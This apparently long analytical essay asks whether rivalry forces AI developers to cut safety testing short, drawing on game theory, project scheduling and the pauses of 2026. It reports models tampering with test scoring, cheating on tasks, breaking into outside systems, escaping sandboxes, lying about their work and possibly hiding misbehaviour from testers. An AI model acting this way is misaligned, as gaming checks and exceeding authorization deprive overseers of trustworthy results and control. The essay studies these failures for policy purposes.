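OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation plausibly speeds up any test made up of many separate questions whose answers a program can grade. One of OpenAI's tests for invented facts, for example, has 4,000 short questions, which a computer can send to the model at the same time.

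AI can also speed up some of the reading. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's task attempts for signs of cheating. In METR's earlier tests of GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR (2026) has since released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of tests in the cloud.

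Interpreting a score is harder. In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to make a computing operation run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, it successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that the operation appeared to take almost no time. A scoring program that relied on the timer would have recorded excellent results. METR's staff therefore manually re-scored clear cases of cheating.

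People also have to check the tests. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When staff read failed attempts by a checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they identified seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or relied on tools the model did not have. Excluding them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The change did not affect METR's view of the risk, but staff would not have found the faulty tasks from automated scoring alone.

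How METR counted cheating made much more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. All three figures come from the same set of attempts, so running the tasks again would produce more data but would not settle which figure to believe. To settle that, METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or a better account of what can be inferred from the cheating about the model's abilities.

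Other checks require expert work even with faster computers. Somebody has to build the dataset for a fine-tuning test, and biologists may have to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's reply does not fully answer the complaint about fine-tuning, because automating one set of tests does not make up for leaving out another. The company said that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practices and described its methods openly.

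More testing time would not solve every problem. METR warns that future models may behave better in tests because they have learned to avoid detection. It says traditional testing before release cannot rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Why a count of days says little about thoroughness

The length of a testing period doesn't show how much testing took place without the number of testers and the amount of compute they used, which are rarely published with it. Ten people who test a model for three days do 30 person-days of work, while two people who test it for ten days do 20, so the longer test is less thorough if the work is otherwise the same.

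Access also affects what testers can learn in a given time. METR had GPT-5 for about twice as long as OpenAI says it spent on o3. METR could also read GPT-5's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about whether the results might be misleading. This extra information probably accounts for some of the improvement in that evaluation, but the number of weeks alone doesn't show how much.

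The value of testing time also depends on which version of the model is tested. A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the model that customers would receive. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. Early access to a nearly identical checkpoint gives testers more time with little drawback, but if the model changes substantially afterwards, they spend some of that time studying a version that won't be released.

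The end of the testing period can be unclear when a developer releases a model in stages. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and planned a general release in the coming weeks, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Any testing during those weeks would come after the partners had access but before the general release.

The time left over after the necessary checks is more informative than the total time allowed. By Saurin's definition, a week for tests that take three days leaves more slack than six months for tests that take seven months. GPT-4o's testers had a week, and by their representative's account they needed all or nearly all of it, so they had little time to investigate an alarming result and test a correction before the launch. OpenAI's fallback plan, if the tests found something alarming, was to launch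 an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

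## Whether rivals impose the deadlines or developers choose them

GPT-4o's testers had to finish within a week because OpenAI had already fixed the launch date. If managers could have moved that date without much harm to the business, they created the shortage of time themselves. They had much less freedom if a later launch would have lost many customers to a rival. The argument about AI developers rests on the assumption that rivals set the pace, but a date can be hard to move for other reasons too.

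### Imposed, competitive and chosen deadlines

An imposed deadline comes from outside the organization, and nobody inside can change it. A spacecraft bound for Mars, for example, has a launch window of a few weeks roughly every 26 months, when the two planets are in suitable positions. If engineers miss the window because they need another month to check the spacecraft, they have to wait about two years for the next one.

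A developer facing a competitive deadline can release a model a month late, but it loses sales while a rival offers something better, and the loss grows with each week. Managers set chosen deadlines for their own reasons, such as a conference or a wish to keep staff focused. Missing one may be embarrassing, but the company loses little else.

AI developers face few deadlines as fixed as a rocket's launch window, because a model that is ready in June will still work in July. The dispute is therefore about how far competition, rather than the developer's own choice, sets release dates. Many dates probably reflect both, since managers may pick one partly because they fear a rival or because investors expect new revenue.

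If rivals set the pace, we would expect a developer to bring releases forward when a competitor launches a strong model, and to lose customers when it delays. If managers set the pace, we would expect release dates to follow internal plans and delays to lose the developer few customers. Records of what managers said when somebody asked for more time would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

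The timing of a release alone reveals little about the reason for it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI may have wanted to draw attention away from a competitor, or the model may have been ready.

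OpenAI has also given a technical reason for its faster releases. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy on dangerous capabilities that it revised in April 2025, says the company could release better models more often because advances in reasoning produced new abilities with less training. This explains how OpenAI could release models faster, but not why it did so instead of using the gain to test each model for longer. Competition is an obvious possible reason.

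### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how a rival can make hurrying worthwhile. Suppose two developers each choose between long and short testing for their next model, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of profit.

| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff to the developer | Payoff after a charge of 3 for short testing |
|---|---|---|---|
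| Long | Long | 6 | 6 |
| Long | Short | 2 | 2 |
| Short | Long | 8 | 5 |
| Short | Short | 4 | 1 |

Without the charge, a developer whose rival tests for a long time gets 6 by doing the same and 8 by hurrying. If the rival hurries, the developer gets 2 by testing for a long time and 4 by hurrying. Hurrying therefore yields two more units whatever the rival does. Both developers hurry and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both tested for a long time.

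Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term from game theory to the leading AI companies. More than 1,200 of their employees signed a 2026 petition stating that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The signatories work close to the decisions, so their view carries some weight. But Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and a company has an interest in blaming its pace on rivals.

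Now suppose that a hurried release causes harm, and that the expected loss to the developer responsible is 3, perhaps through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. Against a rival that tests for a long time, hurrying now yields 5 instead of 8, while long testing yields 6. Against a rival that hurries, hurrying yields 1 instead of 4, while long testing yields 2. Long testing is now better by one unit whatever the rival does.

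The rival is just as competitive as before, and a developer still gains two units of sales by hurrying. The developer changes its choice because it now bears more than two units of the expected harm. If the total harm were 30 units, a developer that bore 5% of it would bear 1.5 units and still hurry, while one that bore 10% would bear 3 units and test properly. Whether competition leads to short testing therefore depends partly on who bears the harm.

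The numbers are invented, and real developers make such choices repeatedly and can watch each other. The largest disasters are also a special case, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes.

### An experiment on an idealised AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Each participant played a company competing with one other. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs.

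In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

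Players also earned small sums in each round. Two Safe players got 1 unit each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If one played Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player got 0.6 and the Unsafe player got 2.4. Unlike in the game above, two players who hurried earned more per round than two who were careful. But at the end, a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

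These rules made a small risk very attractive. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback (90% divided by nine), and it raised the expected prize from 50 units for a tie to 90 for a likely win.

On average, participants chose Unsafe in 58% of rounds after the first. The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People in the 90% group did not play more safely than people in the 60% group, and those who took more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to play Unsafe. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, compared with 56% in each of the other two groups.

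The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis done after those predictions had failed. The clearest is that players tended to copy their opponents. In the two most detailed models, players who had just played Safe had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of playing Unsafe next if their opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The model registered in advance gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

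Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two detailed models, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, a barely significant effect. In the other, the reduction was about a fifth and not significant. In simpler models that averaged over all situations, a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe choices, perhaps because choosing Unsafe was how players got ahead.

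The results apply only loosely to companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The players risked a few pounds of their own, whereas a careless AI developer can harm people who have no part in the race. The players also had no customers, regulators or safety staff to answer to. The copying still suggests that one careless competitor may make others less careful.

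### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause drew immediate criticism, according to Fortune (2025).

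The two-developer game can model the reasoning behind the clause. Once one dangerous system is available without safeguards, people can already misuse it, so a second may add less harm. Suppose the penalty for hurrying is 3 when the rival tests properly but only 1 when the rival also hurries. Against a careful rival, a developer still gets 6 from long testing and 5 from hurrying. Against a hurried rival, it gets 2 from long testing and 3 from hurrying. Each developer now does best by copying the other, so both may test properly or both may hurry, depending on what each expects the other to do.

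OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent that slide, and the requirement to announce any change makes it harder to adjust quietly. The clause covers safeguards but not testing time. It shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safety rules, but it is not evidence that the company has used the permission.

Another rule in the same framework put safety ahead of the schedule. If a model reached the Critical level in a category such as hacking, OpenAI was to stop developing it until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to that level. The rewrite leaves the future of both rules uncertain.

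### The "code red" of December 2025

Competition had a more direct effect on OpenAI's priorities in December 2025. According to press reports, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 and that executives had overruled them. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the model but was not the reason for releasing it that week.

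If the Journal's account is right, managers could have set a later date and chose not to, though Google gave them a strong reason to hurry. They also delayed advertising, so keeping up with Google apparently mattered more to them than the income from ads. The employees reportedly wanted a better product, and the episode does not show that anyone cut safety tests short.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

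Eight months later OpenAI slowed down. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking.

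OpenAI held back its largest planned run of such training for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It also said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not say by how many days.

The cost to the business is hard to establish. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without putting a figure on either. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that investigating the breach had used $4 million to $15 million of computing, which is trivial compared with the company's reserves. Other research and product work continued during the pause, and Astra still came out in early September, so the pause gave rivals little chance to win customers from OpenAI.

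The slowdown also affected safety research. Many training and testing jobs that used Astra had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, though OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A pause in training does not automatically give safety teams more time, because they need some of the same systems.

The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

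During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. The exercise shows that a short delay can improve security, though OpenAI might have been able to run it without stopping other work. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws partly on TechCrunch. The company also said it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

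OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It had planned to release the model in October, shortly after two other new models in September. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

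GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November instead. The cancelled launch could have fallen on any day in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an update. GPT-6.1 might have sold well in that time, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much income the company gave up.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation. He argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and he wanted to know how OpenAI had reached this one. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a rule it would follow again or made an exception after a bad summer.

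Other developers slowed some of their work too. Anthropic paused some of its training environments, and Meta delayed its Muse model. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Anthropic had found in a review prompted by OpenAI's report on the breach that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents of its own. A developer that hurries in response to a rival's launch can evidently also become more careful after a rival's accident.

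Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone its next training run by six weeks, and the delay had barely begun by early December. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median time a model has recently held first place in Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could miss a turn in the lead.

### Whether the time was always available

These cases show that the developers could change their schedules. OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training and cancelled a launch with little notice, yet it had a new model on sale by mid-November. Its managers could have found a few extra weeks at an earlier stage if they had been willing to accept the consequences.

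It is less clear that pausing cost little. In the two-developer game, a serious incident raises the penalty for hurrying without reducing the sales that hurrying brings. A developer might estimate the penalty at 1 in June and 3 in August, after its agents have attacked another company, and so hurry in June and pause in August. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The danger had presumably existed before July, so the breach probably changed managers' view of the risk more than the risk itself. If so, the time was available earlier, and managers had underestimated its value.

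The pauses also did less commercial harm than a full stop would have. OpenAI kept selling its existing models and continued some of its research. Several developers slowed within a few months of one another, which limited how much any of them could gain on the rest. A pause in training delays models that are still months from release, so some of the harm may not yet have appeared in sales figures.

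One way to test whether rivals impose the deadlines is to see what happens when a developer delays without an incident while its rivals carry on. Anthropic's six-week postponement is the closest example. According to InfoCom, the company said it had made the decision independently of any security incidents, which counts against the view that developers slow down only after something goes wrong. But that is Anthropic's own account, it had disclosed incidents of its own that summer, and it had just raised $81 billion. The argument that rivals leave developers no time will be harder to make if Anthropic keeps its customers while OpenAI and Google release new models, and much better supported than it is now if Anthropic loses many of them.

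## How far money can buy time

Anthropic gave up six weeks of training time to improve safety and security. With $131 billion on hand, it might instead have hired more people and rented more chips to finish the same work without a delay. The argument about AI developers depends on the assumption that money cannot replace time in this way. Project planners and economists have studied that trade for decades, and their results suggest that it is possible for only some kinds of work.

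### The time-cost curve

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes how to calculate the cost of finishing a project sooner. A planner lists the jobs, records which ones must wait for others and estimates how long each will take. The longest chain of jobs that must follow one another, called the critical path, sets the length of the whole project, so speeding up a job outside it saves no time.

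Each job has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, the shortest possible at any price. To shorten the project, managers first speed up the critical jobs where saving a day costs least, then the more expensive ones. The time-cost curve plots the lowest cost for each finishing date. As the date moves earlier, the cost rises slowly and then more steeply, because managers make the cheapest savings first. The curve stops at the crash point, where no job that still holds up the project can go any faster. Beyond that point, more spending saves no time, so the shadow price of money is zero.

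Kelley and Walker tried the method on the chemical company DuPont's plans for a $10 million plant. They calculated that DuPont could finish two months early at no extra cost, or four months early if it raised direct costs by 1%. Saving time cost little because only about 10% of the jobs were critical. They acknowledged that the first two months may have been padding or error in the original estimate, and DuPont didn't use these schedules to run the project. In another case, the calculated plan needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and allowing for the shortage lengthened the critical path by about 20%. An AI developer may have the same difficulty with biologists or experienced red teamers, whom it can't easily hire at a week's notice.

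### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975), who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued that extra workers often make a software job take longer. Kelley and Walker had assumed that they never do. Brooks summarized his view as a law, "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he called it an outrageous oversimplification.

Three programmers have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress, and at least seven person-months of work remain. Five people can do only five person-months of work in the last month. The project is late anyway, and the manager also has to divide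 the work again and test it for longer.

Brooks thought testing was the hardest part of a schedule to compress. Programmers often can't find the next fault until they have fixed the last one, and they don't know in advance how many there will be. People also tend to overestimate how much time they can save. In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005) compared standard assumptions about schedule compression with data from 161 industry projects and found the assumptions generally too optimistic.

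A simple formula combines these effects:

T = s + W/n + c(n − 1)

T is the number of weeks the project takes, and n is the number of people. The serial work takes s weeks however many people there are. W is the parallel work in person-weeks, and c is the coordination time, in weeks, that each added person creates. Suppose testing a model involves 3 weeks of serial work and 40 person-weeks of parallel work, and each added person adds 0.05 weeks of coordination, or two hours of a 40-hour week. The last column of the table assumes that the developer pays everyone for the whole period.

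| People | Weeks to finish | Person-weeks paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 56 |
| 10 | 7.45 | 74.5 |
| 20 | 5.95 | 119 |
| 28 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 60 | 6.6 | 397 |

Growing the team from five people to ten saves almost four weeks and adds about 5 person-weeks of work for each week saved. Growing it from ten to twenty saves a week and a half and adds about 30 person-weeks for each week saved. Another eight people save little more than a day. The project finishes soonest with about 28 people, the square root of W/c, and hiring more delays it.

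The serial work alone takes three weeks, so no team can finish in that time. Halving the serial work would save any team a week and a half, far more than a team of 20 could save by hiring. One way to do this is to start some of it earlier, on a checkpoint.

The formula may understate the trouble with large teams. Brooks pointed out that if everyone must coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs grows much faster than the team, from 45 among ten people to 378 among 28. But his law concerns people who join a project that is already late. A developer that hires and trains testers six months before it needs them avoids much of the problem, so money buys more time when managers spend it early.

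### Know-how that takes time to build

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) pointed out that a firm has to build some assets itself, such as research know-how or the trust of its customers. They used the term "time compression diseconomies" for the reduced return from building them quickly. A firm that spends a certain amount on research each year gains more know-how than one that spends twice as much each year for half as long, even though the total spending is the same. Similarly, they argued, business students learn less in one year than in two, even if everything except the time is doubled.

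Later evidence suggests that the penalty is less common than the theory implies. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated how cost varied with speed in 459 oil and gas projects between 1997 and 2010. Going faster would have raised the cost of only 12% of the projects. It would have lowered the cost of the rest, and the average saving from finishing a month sooner was $6.3 million. Most firms were apparently wasting time that better management could have recovered, much like the padding in DuPont's schedule.

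Learning may differ from construction. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021) found in *The origins of time compression diseconomies* that the British fertility clinics that grew fastest were slower to improve their success rates. The slowdown was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases and smaller at those that employed someone to coordinate the specialists. An AI developer that doubled its safety staff in a few months might likewise get test results sooner, but its skill at interpreting them might not improve as quickly. Neither study was an experiment, and AI safety research does not closely resemble either industry.

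### Operation Warp Speed

The American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines is evidence that money can buy time. A new vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The programme began in May 2020, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), and regulators authorized the first two vaccines for emergency use that December.

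Money removed much of the wait for manufacturing. Companies usually build up large-scale production after a vaccine has succeeded in trials, because the doses are worthless if it fails. This time they started during the trials, with governments bearing much of the financial risk. GAO found that companies also combined or overlapped some trial phases. This saved time too, but risked wasting money on a later phase if the earlier results turned out badly.

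Large trials saved more time, because researchers needed a certain number of infections before they could compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group, and infections accumulate faster among more people. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in their main trial and Moderna about 30,000 in its own, and both trials began on 27 July 2020. If 1% of unvaccinated volunteers caught the disease each month, 15,000 of them would produce 150 cases in one month, while 1,500 would take ten months to produce as many.

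Recruiting more volunteers could not shorten the wait for side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies to follow participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine appeared to be more than 90% effective, but it didn't yet have enough safety data to apply for authorization. It applied on 20 November. The three weeks between doses and the two months of follow-up made up about 12 of the 17 weeks from the start of the trial to the application. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

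The FDA also decided how much of the waiting had to happen before people could use the vaccines. The main trials were still running in January 2021, even for the two authorized vaccines, according to GAO's *Overview of the Four Vaccine Platform Technologies Considered by Operation Warp Speed*. Some of the serial work therefore happened after release, and some happened before the programme began, since scientists had studied the technology behind both vaccines for decades.

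AI developers could copy the parts that money sped up. They could build tests for dangerous abilities that no model has yet, reserve chips for testing before they know how many they will need, and test several checkpoints at once even though they will discard most of them. None of this would replace observing a finished model's behavior over time.

### Which safety tasks money can speed up

Safety work includes tasks of both kinds, and many that fall in between.

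| Task | Would more staff or compute shorten it? | What sets the minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Running large sets of test prompts | Yes, almost in proportion | The longest single run |
| Red teaming | Mostly, if people look for different things | The time each person needs to get to know the model |
| Fine-tuning tests | Partly, since several runs can go on at once | The length of one training run |
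| Testing a model on tasks that take it days | Partly, since many attempts can go on at once | The length of one attempt |
| Finding and correcting faults | Only a little | Each correction needs a test before the next one |
| Learning from how people use a model | Very little | The time it takes for problems to appear |
| Research that builds on earlier results | Only a little | Each result has to exist before the next can use it |

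Red teaming shows why the division is imprecise. A larger team can put in the same number of hours sooner, but one person who spends a hundred hours with a model has more chance to follow up on their own discoveries than a hundred people who spend an hour each. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a larger team would have found in two weeks what GPT-4's testers found only after two months.

Compute has a similar limit. Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that many steps in a training run or experiment have to wait for earlier steps. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but finishing a single long experiment sooner requires faster chips or other technical advances.

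Some lessons can't be learned until a dangerous system exists. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, doubts that anyone can give well-grounded answers about AI's help with biological weapons before there are models that clearly provide it. He thinks mature risk management could easily take decades to develop. He proposes that companies adopt imperfect safety rules early and revise them often, which would let them start learning sooner, though each round of learning would take just as long. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, and the proposal suits companies that don't want to wait for mature rules. It also carries the danger that one of the early lessons could be a catastrophe.

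### Soares's argument about serial research

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks alignment most needs serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. In *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022), he imagines that it would take 1,000 person-years of research to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work. Researchers could do 900 of those person-years in parallel, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that would each take 25 years from start to finish.

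In Soares's example, there is just enough time to solve four serial problems if AGI is 26 years away. If someone brings AGI forward by two years, those problems remain unsolved, even if all 900 years of parallel work get done in exchange. The serial work would be cheap because it needs only about four people at a time, but no amount of money would speed it up. Soares uses the example against researchers who say their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than it advances AI capabilities. He argues that such work may use up irreplaceable years to finish tasks that more people could have done later.

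He expects work based on observing current models to be more parallel, since many people can observe at once. Work that depends on having the right concepts is more serial. He thinks that in the worst case, a field has to train a new generation of researchers on a flawed theory before anyone can see past it.

Readers of the post raised several objections:

- Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. Engineers can divide their work more easily, as the rapid technical progress during wars suggests. Another commenter replied that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers will be useful only after somebody has worked out the basic approach.
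- Researchers may not know which work is serial. If they need the results of parallel work to find out where to concentrate, putting serial work first could be a mistake.
- Some research may need better models. One commenter gave the example of image-recognition systems, where the internal features of small, simple networks make little sense to people but those of larger ones mostly do. Waiting for more capable AI would then be part of the serial work.
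- People may not need a complete theory. If practical methods can keep roughly human-level AI under control, that AI could help to align its successors.

The 25 years in the example are invented, and Soares says his actual view is more complicated. His reasoning still holds for any essential piece of research that takes longer than the time remaining. The last objection matters most for well-funded developers because it implies they could use money to produce research time. Anthropic has begun to test that possibility.

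### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to train other models to behave better. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs).

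Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitor approved its code, the agent trained a small, freely available model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could use it. Agents could not copy answers from stronger models or train on the test questions. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

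For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers worked on seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

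Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 at $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. One human researcher cost up to $1,200 for the day. The comparison favours the agents, however, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it was probably partly luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the model and preserved its general abilities, so the human baseline looks rather weak.

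In a separate trial, agents running on a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is a strong result for so little time, but the agents had been trying to raise that particular score, and the test covered only the same ten problems.

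The study shows that compute can replace researchers' time when a test gives a quick and reliable score. It gives much less reason to expect this when experiments are slow. If five agents share 150 attempts, each makes 30 in a row, which takes 15 hours at half an hour per training run. If each run took three days, the same search would take 90 days. A developer could use 150 agents to run every attempt at once, but then no attempt could build on the results of another. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when an AI works for days at a time.

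Agents may be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training. In the formula, cutting coordination time per worker from 0.05 to 0.01 weeks would lower the shortest possible time from 5.8 weeks to about 4.3, reached with 63 workers. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a large team of them may explore fewer ideas than its size suggests.

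Research without a clear score is harder to hand over to AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model, even if none of the agents had tried to deceive anyone. People have to check such work, and they can review only a limited amount. The agents in Anthropic's study also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers caught these cases but noted that the agents had not tried very hard to hide them.

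### Whether automation speeds up both sides

A developer can use the same kind of agent to make its models more powerful. Capability research often suits agents better than safety research does, because a model's problem-solving is easier to measure than its trustworthiness. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

In the testing example, automation could leave a developer with less spare time even if it makes the tests faster. With 28 people, the tests take 5.8 weeks. If the developer releases a model every seven weeks, as OpenAI did on average in the first half of 2026, it has 1.2 weeks to spare before the next release. If automation removes all the parallel work and coordination, only the three serial weeks remain. But if it also halves the time between releases to three and a half weeks, the developer has only half a week to spare. The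 developer could test several models at once, but it would have less time to apply what it learned from one to the next.

Capability research also has steps that must happen in sequence, including long training runs. Trammell argues that automation might therefore speed up AI progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly developers get better at dividing research among many agents and combining their findings, and researchers have barely begun to measure that improvement.

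Developers also decide how to allocate their automated researchers. A developer that assigned most of them to safety, or kept its release schedule while its tests became faster, would have more time for checking than it has now. A developer that feared losing its lead might instead use its automated researchers to release models sooner.

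## What deadlines do to safety checks when money is available

Automation may shorten the tests on a new model, but people still have to judge the results before the launch. Most research on hurried organizations can't isolate the effect of a deadline on these judgements, because organizations short of time are usually short of money as well. A few studies come closer. The best known concerns the FDA, which began to receive much more money in the 1990s on condition that it met deadlines.

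### Drug reviews with more money and fixed dates

Before 1992, the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained it was too slow. The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time, within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. The 12-month limit became ten months after 1997. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

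Reviewers bunched their approvals just before the deadlines. Among priority drugs that the FDA eventually approved, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals showed no such peak before the law.

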